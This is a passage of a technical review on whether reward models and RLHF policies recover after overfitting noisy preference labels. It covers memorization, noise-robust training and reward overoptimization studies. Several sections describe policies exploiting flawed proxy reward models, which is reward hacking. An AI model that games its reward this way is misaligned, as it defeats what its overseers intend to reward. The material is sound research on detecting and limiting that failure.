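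The noise condition is harder to meet. In Heckel and Yilmaz's model, random noise does the same damage to every feature, and that damage shrinks as the number of examples grows. Random flips would barely affect a single weight for length estimated from 100,000 pairs. They would do most of their damage to the many detailed features that make up correctness, as in the swapped example, where the error rises and never comes back down.

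Mistakes that annotators share could cause the missing rise in error. Suppose length deserves a weight of 1 but annotators reward it as if the weight were 1.5, and the slow group is unchanged. The learned weight for length passes 1 on its way to 1.5. Total error falls from 2.00 to 0.98, rises to 1.15, and then falls to 0.34 as the model learns correctness. Unlike the error from random noise, the error from this bias doesn't shrink with more data, and it accounts for 0.25 of the remaining 0.34. The final reward model would judge correctness well but still overrate long answers. Held-out labels with the same bias would hide the temporary rise in error, because moving the weight from 1 to 1.5 would look like an improvement.

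All of this is a hypothesis. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of bias in reward models, offers some support for the idea that length is a strong cue. A correction based only on length raised accuracy on a benchmark's hard pairs from 42.0% to 72.0% and lowered it on the easy pairs from 87.6% to 46.3%. That was a single run, and it doesn't show when the model learned to use length. The closest evidence on timing comes from reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, where *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) reports that a language model's reward for correct formatting levelled off early, while its reward for correct answers kept rising. The formatting did no harm, however, so there was no decline to recover from.

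Pretraining may also weaken the case for the hypothesis. It teaches a large language model a good deal about correctness before the model is trained on any preference labels, so the model might only need to learn that annotators value correctness. The difference in speed could then be far smaller than a hundredfold, and the two low points could merge into one. One could test the hypothesis directly by training a reward model for many epochs and tracking its performance on two sets of carefully checked pairs, one where the longer answer is correct and one where the shorter answer is.

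### Where the preference loss differs

The regression minimizes squared error, so every weight converges to a finite value. The Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(gap), never reaches zero. Once a model ranks every training pair as labelled, it can still lower the loss by making all the gaps larger.

The two losses behave alike while the gaps are small. Stephenson and Lee show that training with cross-entropy, the general form of this loss, follows the squared-error equations when scores are close to zero. For preferences, this amounts to replacing σ(z) with the straight line 1/2 + z/4. At a gap of 1, the line gives 75% instead of 73%, but at a gap of 3 it gives an impossible 125%. The formula for R(t) therefore describes early training reasonably well, but becomes a poor guide once the model is confident.

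*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) describes what happens later, using a linear classifier and a loss with a similar tail. When a boundary can separate the training examples perfectly, the weights keep growing in proportion to log t while their direction settles. The examples nearest the boundary come to determine the updates. If one class has more of these examples than the other, they can push the classifier's constant term away from its best value, an effect Vedantam and colleagues call unlearning. The constant term stays bounded while the weights grow, so its influence eventually fades and the classifier improves again.

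This late improvement can happen without wrong labels or slow features, but a reward model can't improve in the same way. The preference loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, so a constant added to every score cancels out. Growing scores can still affect the measured curve, because they raise the loss on held-out pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

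## Reward models trained on the same comparisons more than once

Reward modelling is the closest match to the image experiments in which test error fell a second time. But developers seldom train on the same comparisons twice, because a second pass tends to make the reward model worse. Few have had a reason to test whether the model would improve again after ten or a hundred passes.

### The second pass

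According to *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024), OpenAI found while building InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, that it could generally train a reward model for only one epoch before the loss on held-out comparisons could rise.

A reward model can also overfit within one epoch if the same answers appear in many comparisons. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update. The number of epochs can therefore understate how often a model has trained on the same text.

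Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, describes a more drastic failure. Cohere found that its reward models memorized heavily, causing a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second epoch over the same data. It therefore split training into two stages, starting with a single epoch on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons that an ensemble of other reward models had relabelled. The collapse on the second epoch does not show whether performance would recover by a tenth, and Cohere had no commercial reason to continue.

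A rise in test loss is also weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because the loss depends on how confident the model is. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly, and its two scores differ by 1 on every pair. Its average loss is 0.61. If further training triples every gap without changing any rankings, the loss rises to 0.95, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving both responses the same score.

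Gaps of this size do occur. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a standard Bradley-Terry reward model on HelpSteer2 and tested it on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs. The model scored the worse answer higher in 433 pairs, by 3.8 on average and by as much as 20. A pair misranked by 3.8 adds more than five times as much loss as a pair whose answers get equal scores. So if only the test loss has risen, the model may still rank answers as well as before, and one has to check accuracy to know whether it got worse.

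### Three epochs, and sometimes ten

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) report both in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* They used two collections of conversations in which people chose between answers to their own prompts. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from some 1,400 users around the world. The English part of Community Alignment, which they call Community, has about 137,000 pairs from some 770 users in India and the United States. They trained 25 reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. For each run, they left out a different fifth of the users and tested the model on those users' pairs.

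Validation loss and accuracy were both best after one epoch. By the end of the third, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. The team trained for three epochs to study memorization.

Training loss meanwhile dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch. During the first epoch every pair is new to the model, so the training loss behaves like a held-out loss. By the second epoch the model has already trained on every pair. Learning what makes answers good in general would lower the loss gradually, so a sudden drop between epochs must come from memory of particular pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the model had memorized all the data. The drops alone don't prove that it had fitted every label, but other measurements in the same study show that it had fitted most of them.

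The team continued five of the PRISM runs to ten epochs, and the steps in the training loss continued. For these runs, the team plots the training loss and the size of the gradients, but not the validation accuracy. It reports only that longer runs had substantially worse validation scores, and doesn't mention an upturn. A full recovery within ten epochs is therefore unlikely, but a small rise from a low point at, say, epoch six would still fit that description.

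The declines of two and three points may understate the damage, because the test labels are as noisy as the training labels. If a fifth of the test labels were flipped at random, measured changes in accuracy would be 0.6 times their true size, and the real declines would be 3.3 and 5 points. But these labels record what individual users liked, and many pairs may have no correct label.

The best point may also have come before the end of the first epoch. Each Community user picked one answer out of four, and the team paired it with each of the other three. The model therefore trained on every chosen answer three times per epoch, and this kind of repetition had caused problems for InstructGPT.

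### What the model memorizes

To measure memorization pair by pair, Verhoeven and colleagues compared the runs that included a pair with the runs that left it out:

memorization = average probability of the recorded choice when the pair was in training − the same average when it was not

If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.9 whether or not the pair is in its training data, the pair scores zero, because the model could work out the answer from other data. If the probability is 0.9 with the pair and 0.4 without it, the pair scores 0.5, and the model has mostly memorized that label. High scores were rare because the model could predict the recorded choice for most pairs without training on them.

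The pairs with high memorization scores tended to go against the preferences the models showed on unseen pairs. There, the models favoured longer and more complex answers, answers that complied with the request, and, in PRISM, answers in the style of the chatbots that users liked best. When a user had chosen a short answer or a refusal, the model usually got the pair wrong unless it had trained on that pair. Among the PRISM pairs with the highest scores, the chosen answer was typically brief and sometimes a single word.

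The regression at two speeds would suggest this order, with length learned early because it applies to every pair. But for a second descent, the model must also learn something better later, such as when a short answer is the right one. Over three epochs, these models seem to have memorized individual exceptions instead, and on new pairs they went back to favouring length.

The memorized labels may be correct. A user who asked a yes-or-no question may well have wanted a one-word answer. In Community, the models did worst on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second recruitment wave meant to broaden the sample. The team found no difference between these users and the others in their English or choice of topics. A reward model can't easily distinguish an unusual but sincere preference from a mistake, and it has to memorize either one.

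The models fitted pairs most firmly when the user's preference was strong, even though a strong preference didn't make unseen pairs much easier to predict. The team calls this a misallocation, since an ideal reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorize the close calls. The method may explain part of this pattern. On PRISM, the training loss included the strength of each user's preference. On Community, the team estimated strength from how far different users agreed about the same answers, and a model without the user's identity as an input can't fit both choices when two users disagree. Repeating the experiment with a model three times larger gave similar results, with slightly more memorization and little improvement on unseen pairs.

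### Adding wrong labels on purpose

In PRISM and Community, nobody knows which labels are wrong. Afsharrad and colleagues used HelpSteer2, where each pair has a grade on a seven-point scale from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (the first answer is much better). They replaced some of the grades with random ones and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model for five epochs on the corrupted versions of the data. The model predicts both the winner and the grade, by learning cut-off points between neighbouring grades along with the scores. They then tested it on pairs without the added errors.

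| Grades replaced at random | Preferences reversed | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The second column follows from the grading scale. A random grade has the wrong sign three times in seven, so replacing a quarter of the grades reverses only about 11% of the preferences. The 50% row is closest to the error rates estimated for HH-RLHF. At that level, the model's score fell by almost nine points on RewardBench and two and a half on RM-Bench, another public benchmark.

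In a second set of runs, the team moved grades up or down by one level. Accuracy hardly changed, even when they moved every grade. But a one-level shift never reverses a preference. It can turn "slightly better" into a tie or "better", but not into "slightly worse". These runs show that the method tolerates small grading errors, which are a much easier problem than wrong preferences.

The accuracies in the table don't show how a model changed during training. The team kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so a model could have peaked and then declined without affecting its score. The team also tracked each run on validation pairs without added noise. Those curves were lower when more of the grades were random, and the team describes no dip or recovery in any of them.

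That is less informative than it sounds, because the models never fitted the wrong labels. When every grade was random, accuracy on the training set barely improved over five epochs. Afsharrad and colleagues take the poor fit in the runs with shifted grades as a sign that the model resists noise, but it may not have trained for long enough. HelpSteer2 has about 8,700 training pairs, so five epochs at 64 pairs per update come to fewer than 700 updates, and the learning rate was low. With the original labels, after five epochs the model predicted the exact grade on 60% of training pairs but only 30% of test pairs, so it had begun to memorize. The random grades were harder to fit, and the runs ended too early to show what fitting them would do.

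The team did see one kind of temporary setback. When the penalty that keeps the cut-off points small was moderate, the cut-off points stayed still for long stretches and then jumped to new values. The team reports that the model's scores became less reliable during the jumps and settled again afterwards. It left checkpoints from these periods out of its evaluations and doesn't say how far accuracy fell. A developer who stopped training during a jump would have done better to continue. But the moving cut-off points caused this setback, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't have cut-off points.

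### Methods that resist wrong labels

Several recent methods aim to keep a reward model from learning wrong labels at all. One of them, SelectiveRM by Pan and colleagues, uses optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one collection of points to another with the smallest total mismatch. SelectiveRM matches training labels to the model's predictions. A label and a prediction match well when they agree and the answers they belong to are similar in meaning. The method can leave a fixed share of the examples unmatched, ideally the share that is mislabelled, and it leaves out the ones that match worst. It will probably leave out an answer labelled "bad" among many similar answers labelled "good".

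They flipped 20% of the labels in three datasets and tested the models on unflipped labels. The scores below are R², the share of the variation in the correct labels that the model explains. A model that scores zero predicts no better than one that always guesses the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| LabelWave | 0.241 | 0.446 | 0.729 |
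| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

For comparison, the team also ran LabelWave, an older method that only sets when training stops. It tracks how much the model's predictions fluctuate, in order to end training before the model fits the wrong labels. LabelWave achieved 67% to 77% of SelectiveRM's improvement over standard training, depending on the dataset. Much of the harm in the standard runs therefore seems to have come from training for too long, even though those runs also used early stopping.

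The early stopping would also have cut off any slow recovery, because each run ended after 30 epochs without improvement on validation data that contained the same kind of flipped labels. The published results are final scores, so they don't show whether any run began to recover before it stopped.

CleanRM, a later method from Pan and colleagues, assumes that the developer has correct labels for a small part of the data, 5% in their experiments. It uses these to estimate, for each answer, the chance μ that a good answer was marked bad and the chance ν that a bad answer was marked good. It then changes the loss. For an answer marked good, the corrected loss is

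corrected loss = [(1 − ν) × (loss if good) − μ × (loss if bad)] / (1 − μ − ν)

with the mirror image for an answer marked bad. If both chances are 20%, a good answer gets the label "good" four times in five and "bad" once in five. Averaging the two corrected losses in those proportions gives exactly the loss the model would have had with the correct label.

The team made some answers more likely to be mislabelled than others. On HelpSteer, standard training then scored an R² of −0.187, which is worse than always predicting the average, while CleanRM scored 0.343. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the scores were 0.652 and 0.803. These are also final scores, from runs with the same 30-epoch limit.

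CleanRM's correction is exact only on average over many possible draws of the labels. A network trains on one draw and can still memorize it. With the usual logarithmic loss, the correction even increases the incentive to memorize. As the model becomes more certain that an answer marked good is good, the loss it would incur if the answer were bad grows without limit. The correction subtracts a fraction of that loss, so the corrected loss falls below zero and keeps falling. CleanRM therefore gives the model a better training target, but someone still has to choose when to stop training.

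Zhu and colleagues study repeated passes directly and trace the overfitting to comparisons that occur only rarely. Suppose the true reward gap between answers A and B is 1, so that about 73% of people prefer A. If 1,000 people compare them and 731 prefer A, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at the correct gap of 1. If only one person compares them, the loss is lowest at an infinite gap in favour of whichever answer that person chose, which is the worse one 27% of the time. They work this out in a toy problem with three possible answers. In real preference data almost every pair is this rare, and a reward model gets sensible results only because it generalises across similar pairs.

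Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, updates the labels as well as the model. After each epoch, every label moves part of the way towards the model's current estimate. If a label gives answer A a probability of 1 and the model gives it 0.3, mixing in a tenth of the model's estimate changes the label to 0.93. Over several epochs, labels that disagree with the model's estimates become softer, and memorizing them lowers the loss by less and less. Zhu and colleagues report that this works better than standard training, both in the toy problem and with neural networks.

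Smoothing would usefully flatten the decline after the first epoch, but we couldn't tell whether the decline would have reversed by itself. Because the labels change during the run, even a clear late improvement would not be a recovery on unchanged data.

SelectiveRM and smoothing both have trouble with mistakes that annotators share. If annotators favour long answers throughout the data, a mislabelled long answer resembles many others with the same error, so SelectiveRM has no basis for excluding it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when errors imitate a real pattern. Smoothing could make the labels worse, because a model that has already learned to favour length would give low probability to correct labels that prefer shorter answers, and smoothing would gradually rewrite them. CleanRM should handle this bias better, as long as the people who supply the correct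 labels don't share it.

### Labels from a weaker model

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when the errors follow a pattern. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small language model to stand in for the people. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels alone. The small model tends to fail on the same kinds of example, so the larger one can learn the pattern in its mistakes.

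One of their tasks was reward modelling on comparisons collected for ChatGPT. The large model usually closed only about a tenth of the gap between the small model's accuracy and its own accuracy when trained on correct labels. When the two models were close in size, accuracy on the correct labels typically rose throughout training. When they were far apart, it often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch.

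Repetition can't explain that decline, because the large model had not yet trained on any example twice. It had started to imitate the small model that supervised it. A large pretrained model can already often tell which answers are better, and the first updates mostly teach it to apply that ability to the task. Later updates teach it to reproduce the small model's errors.

This order makes a recovery unlikely. In the regression at two speeds, the error falls a second time when the model learns harmful patterns early and useful ones late. Here the order is reversed, and once a model has copied its supervisor perfectly, the labels contain nothing that could correct it. Burns and colleagues similarly argue that with unlimited data from the small model, the large one should end up imitating it exactly.

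When Burns and colleagues chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on correct labels, the large model closed about 5 percentage points more of the gap on the ChatGPT comparisons than it did at the end of training, and about 15 points more on a set of language tasks. On the language tasks, it also closed about 10 points more than when they chose the checkpoint using the small model's labels. They regard using the correct labels this way as a form of cheating, since nobody supervising a more capable system would have them.

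Later theory supports the view that stopping training early matters. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev et al., 2025) analyses two-layer networks in which only the top layer learns. It proves that a large network trained only on a small network's labels can outperform the small one, and attributes this to early stopping.

Human annotators' errors resemble the small model's when the annotators share a bias, and resemble random flips when they make occasional slips. Training for only one epoch gives some protection against memorizing the slips, but the reward model can still learn a shared bias in that epoch, so the bias requires a different precaution.

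### Why single-epoch runs say little about recovery

In the classifier experiments, the second descent came after the network had fitted many or nearly all of its wrong labels. A reward model trained for one epoch normally stops long before that. In the PRISM runs, the model agreed with about 65% of the labels it had not seen. To reach a training error of 10%, which Nakkiran and colleagues use as a rule of thumb for when a model has fitted its dataset, it would have had to memorize the labels of at least a quarter of its training pairs, or roughly 11,600 out of 46,000. In a single epoch, it sees each pair only once. The training loss dropped again at the start of the third epoch, which suggests that even two epochs had left many labels unfitted.

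A single-epoch run would show no second descent even if longer training would produce one. Most reward models that companies train are probably trained for a single epoch, so they provide almost no evidence against recovery, however many there are. The relevant evidence comes from runs that continued well into memorization, and there are very few of them.

None of the studies described here shows a reward model's held-out accuracy falling and then recovering over repeated passes. The ten-epoch PRISM runs are the best evidence against a recovery, because the models memorized quickly and their validation scores seem only to have got worse. Ten epochs is short compared with the image experiments, but these models had fitted most of their labels within three, so ten epochs may cover more of the curve here than they would there.

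Even if alignment recovered, it might also fall short of its first peak. The high error rates in preference data and the head start from pretraining are two reasons to think so. A third is that the reward models Verhoeven and colleagues examined stored exceptions to the length rule without learning a better rule, though this evidence is indirect and covers only three epochs.

A team could test this directly by taking comparisons with reliable labels, flipping a known share at random, and training a reward model without early stopping until it fits every label, and then for many times longer. After each epoch, the team would measure accuracy and loss separately on the unflipped pairs. The set-up that Pan and colleagues used would need little change, since it trains only a small network on top of a frozen language model and can run for hundreds of epochs with little compute.

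A negative result from that set-up would not settle the question, because the small network may have too little spare capacity, which recovery seems to require. It has only about a million weights for some 28,000 HelpSteer examples. That is fewer per example than the smallest image network that Kubo and colleagues trained, which fitted its wrong labels and never recovered. The test would also need to include a large language model with all of its weights trainable, since that kind of model is most likely to have the capacity.

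## Policies optimized against a learned reward model

A fixed reward model can't memorize any more wrong labels, but the policy trained against it can still overoptimize, so that its answers get better and then worse. Experiments have followed this decline for thousands of training steps, long enough that a recovery might have appeared.

### A gold model in place of human judges

Tracing the decline takes far more judgments of quality than anyone can afford to buy from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a gold reward model, a network of 6 billion parameters whose scores count as the truth within the experiment. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the answer with the higher gold score was always labeled "preferred", so the labels contained no noise. Smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million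 to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. The team then optimized answers against a proxy and used the gold model to measure their quality.

The team optimized against the proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling takes n answers to a prompt from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This involves no training, and a larger n means stronger optimization. Reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy itself in many small steps.

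One of the test prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As n grew, best-of-n sampling picked these answers:

| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that won't stay full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
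| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score rises to the correct answer, falls, and then climbs again. Gao and colleagues point out that single questions don't follow the clean trend seen in the average over many, so a developer who tracked only a handful of prompts could easily mistake a rise like this for a recovery. The gold model also scored a pothole above a sponge in the last row, which shows its limits.

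### Two formulas, each with one peak

Gao and colleagues measure how far the policy has moved as d = √KL, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d is close to a measure of training time. With the starting model's average gold reward set to zero, the curves followed two simple formulas:

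best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The team fitted the constants α and β to each set of runs. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains diminish. This β is different from the strength of the KL penalty, which is usually also written as β.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β log d for reinforcement learning, which gives:

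| Method | Peak at | Height of peak | Whole gain lost at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d = α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | d = α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | d = e^(α/β − 1) | β e^(α/β − 1) | d = e^(α/β) |

Neither formula can represent a recovery. Both slopes only decrease as d grows, so once quality starts to fall, it keeps falling without limit. This proves little about real policies, because Gao and colleagues chose these formulas after trying several others. Stronger evidence comes from the best-of-n formula, which they settled on using data up to n = 1,000 and which still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. If quality had clearly risen a second time within that range, the formula would have fit poorly, but a rise beyond it remains possible.

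### Larger proxies and more comparisons

A larger proxy delayed the decline and raised the peak. In the reinforcement learning runs, β fell steadily as the proxy grew, while α hardly changed. For example, if α is 0.75, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from d = 7.4 to d = 15.6 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

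With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though α and β changed less smoothly with data than with proxy size.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether repeated passes could replace new data. Training a proxy on 2,000 comparisons for four epochs gave the same gold score after optimization as training on them once, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave a much higher one. But the proxies had barely learned anything from so little data, so the result is weak evidence about repeated passes over a large dataset.

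Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached grew as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

Their explanation starts from a simplified model in which the labels carry no information about answers outside the dataset. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of m random draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. The labels therefore limit how good an answer a policy can find, however hard it optimizes. In this model, increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises that limit by only about a tenth.

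### Why the decline happens even with clean labels

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to unfamiliar answers. A proxy learns from answers that the starting model wrote. If the longer answer was always the better one in that data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, even though every label is correct. Optimization then pushes the policy towards answers much longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer improves them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, gives a similar account, in which strong optimization moves a policy towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

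Random errors in the proxy's scores would not by themselves make the gold score decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and the gold score and the error follow bell curves with the same spread. Answers with proxy scores 2 points above the mean would then have gold scores that are, on average, 1 point above the mean. Higher proxy scores would still mean better answers on average, but the gold score would rise less than the proxy score. Because the gold score actually falls, Gao and colleagues conclude that the proxy's errors must be of another kind.

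Overfitting to wrong labels is a different process. An image classifier that memorizes wrong labels still has to classify the same kind of images, whereas policy optimization changes the answers that a fixed reward model has to score. The policy also has no labels to fit, so it never reaches a point where it has fitted them all. The spare capacity that seemed to help large image networks recover has no obvious counterpart here. Nothing in the training signal pushes the policy back, because the proxy score is still rising.

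### What noisy labels add

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) contains the most direct test of how noisy labels affect the policy's curve. The team rebuilt Gao's experiment with public models, using a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model with 7 billion, and proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. Because human annotators often disagree on a quarter of comparisons or more, the team mislabelled 25% of the training pairs and compared the results with those from clean labels. Each proxy trained for five epochs, normally on data from 46,000 prompts. Best-of-n sampling went up to n = 12,500, a KL of about 8.4, and PPO usually ran for 3,000 steps.

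With clean labels, the team had difficulty observing any overoptimization in best-of-n sampling because it couldn't run a large enough n. The noise made the decline easy to see. Under Gao's formula, noise could do this without creating a new kind of failure. As an invented example, suppose α is 1 and noise raises β from 0.2 to 0.3. At β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400 and has fallen only to 1.22 by n = 12,500. At β = 0.3, it peaks at 0.83 when n is about 43 and has fallen to 0.37 by n = 12,500. A moderate increase in the proxy's error can therefore turn a barely visible decline into a steep one.

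Two later experiments used other amounts of noise. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that 15% label noise lowered the gold reward of every training method it compared. Aouad and colleagues added more errors to close pairs, where people also tend to make more mistakes, so that 33.6% of labels differed from the clean version. The peak gold reward still grew roughly with √(log M), although the fit was slightly looser. In their theory, the peak still rises with more comparisons under this kind of noise because the errors average out.

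Noise probably enlarges the proxy's errors in two ways. It makes the proxy's estimate of what people prefer less precise, and over several epochs the proxy can also memorize individual wrong labels. Pan and colleagues emphasize memorization, arguing that it hides the underlying preferences and gives the policy blind spots to exploit. Coste's proxies trained for five epochs, which would have allowed some memorization, but Aouad's trained for only one. None of these experiments varied the number of epochs on noisy labels and then measured the policy's curve, so they can't show how much memorization contributes.

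A low loss on held-out pairs doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Among the reward models that Coste and colleagues trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal validation loss hold up equally well, but their proxies differed greatly in size and training data. Coste's differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. Validation loss may therefore help tell a good reward model from a poor one, but not distinguish between two similar ones. Held-out pairs also contain answers like those in the training data, so they can't show how a reward model will score the different answers that a policy produces later.

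All these curves depend on a gold model, which may miss errors that people would notice. Coste and colleagues describe the answers from their best methods as strong, but one of them puts Seattle's main airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. The 2025 study of behaviour-supported regularization also used human evaluation. With plain PPO, people rated the policy's answers as better after 79 steps than at the start, but much worse by step 158, while the proxy reward rose throughout. So the decline isn't only an artefact of gold models, though two checkpoints can't show whether quality would have recovered later.

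### Ensembles and KL penalties

Coste and colleagues wanted to prevent the decline by training five reward models on the same data, with different random starting values and a different order of examples. The models tend to agree about familiar answers and disagree about strange ones, so disagreement can serve as a warning. The team combined the five scores in three ways:

mean = average score

worst case = lowest score

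uncertainty-weighted = average score − λ × variance of the scores

Suppose four reward models give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 7. The mean is 3, the worst case is 2, and the uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is 1. If all five give another answer 2.5 points, it scores 2.5 by every method. Optimizing the mean therefore favours the first answer, which one model may have badly overrated, while the two cautious methods favour the second.

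In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with 25% label noise. The two cautious methods showed no decline at either noise level, but optimizing the mean still led to a decline when the labels were noisy.

The increase from 30% to 75% probably makes the ensembles' advantage look more sensitive to noise than it was. The same gain is a larger percentage of a lower score, and noise had lowered the single models' scores. In prompt-by-prompt comparisons, the uncertainty-weighted ensemble beat the single models 57.2% of the time with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones. For PPO, the figures were 60.2% and 63.0%, a difference no larger than the variation between individual reward models.

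PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the cautious ensembles only reduced the decline. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then ended with a considerably lower gold score than with the ensembles.

This fits what Gao and colleagues found when they varied the penalty. In their runs, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner. They compare this effect to early stopping but warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings. A strong penalty can turn the decline into a plateau by holding the policy close to its starting point, but this also limits how much gold reward the policy can gain.

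Coste and colleagues repeated the comparison with 35% noise, and the ensembles still helped. They also extended PPO to 10,000 steps with 25% noise and a penalty of 0.01. The ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best, and the team concluded that its method removes the need for early stopping. The team describes no run in which quality fell and later recovered.

The label noise in these experiments was random, which is the kind ensembles handle best. Random errors make reward models disagree on unfamiliar answers, even when the models have trained on the same wrong labels. But if annotators consistently favour long answers, all five models will learn to favour them too. Their scores will then have low variance, so the cautious methods will have little to penalize.

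### Labelling new answers and retraining

If quality falls because the reward model was not trained on the policy's new answers, an obvious remedy is to have people label those answers and retrain the reward model on them. In iterated RLHF, developers repeat this cycle several times.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gold reward is

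R(d) = k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Splitting training into k equal rounds adds βd log k to the reward from a single round of the same total length. This estimate assumes that distances add up from round to round and that α and β stay the same. Every round would then repeat the gain of the first, so four rounds that each stop at their peak would bring four times the gain of one. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down at some point.

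Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF and found diminishing gains. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts and a gold model labelled the new pairs of answers. The researchers then trained a new reward model for five epochs and ran PPO for 6,000 steps.

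In the first round, gold reward collapsed to below zero once the KL passed about 200. When every round started from the original model, the fourth-round policies kept positive scores at high KL. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimization.

Starting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice, but it discards the damaged policy and so doesn't test whether that policy could recover. Wolf and colleagues also tried carrying each policy into the next round. That policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that long optimization had made the policy's answers less varied. Reinforcement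 learning can only reinforce answers the policy still produces, so a policy with little variety has few ways to improve.

A compromise that worked better was to average a policy's weights from the beginning and end of each round and start the next round from the result. Average quality then improved steadily but stayed below that of policies restarted from the original model, and the most overoptimized runs did not recover. Some of the improvement probably came from partly undoing the earlier training.

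These results don't fit Gao's estimate, which assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy. That approach worked worst here. But the test was harsh, because each round ran for a fixed 6,000 steps and could go far past its peak. Wolf and colleagues say that stopping earlier matters when a policy carries over to the next round.

If a developer plotted quality across a whole project like this, the curve could easily fall late in one round and rise in the next. The rise would follow new labels, a new reward model and often a new starting point, so it would not be double descent. For that, quality would have to rise again while the developer kept training the first policy against the first reward model. Wolf's first round continued well past the peak, and the team reports that quality collapsed and did not rise again.

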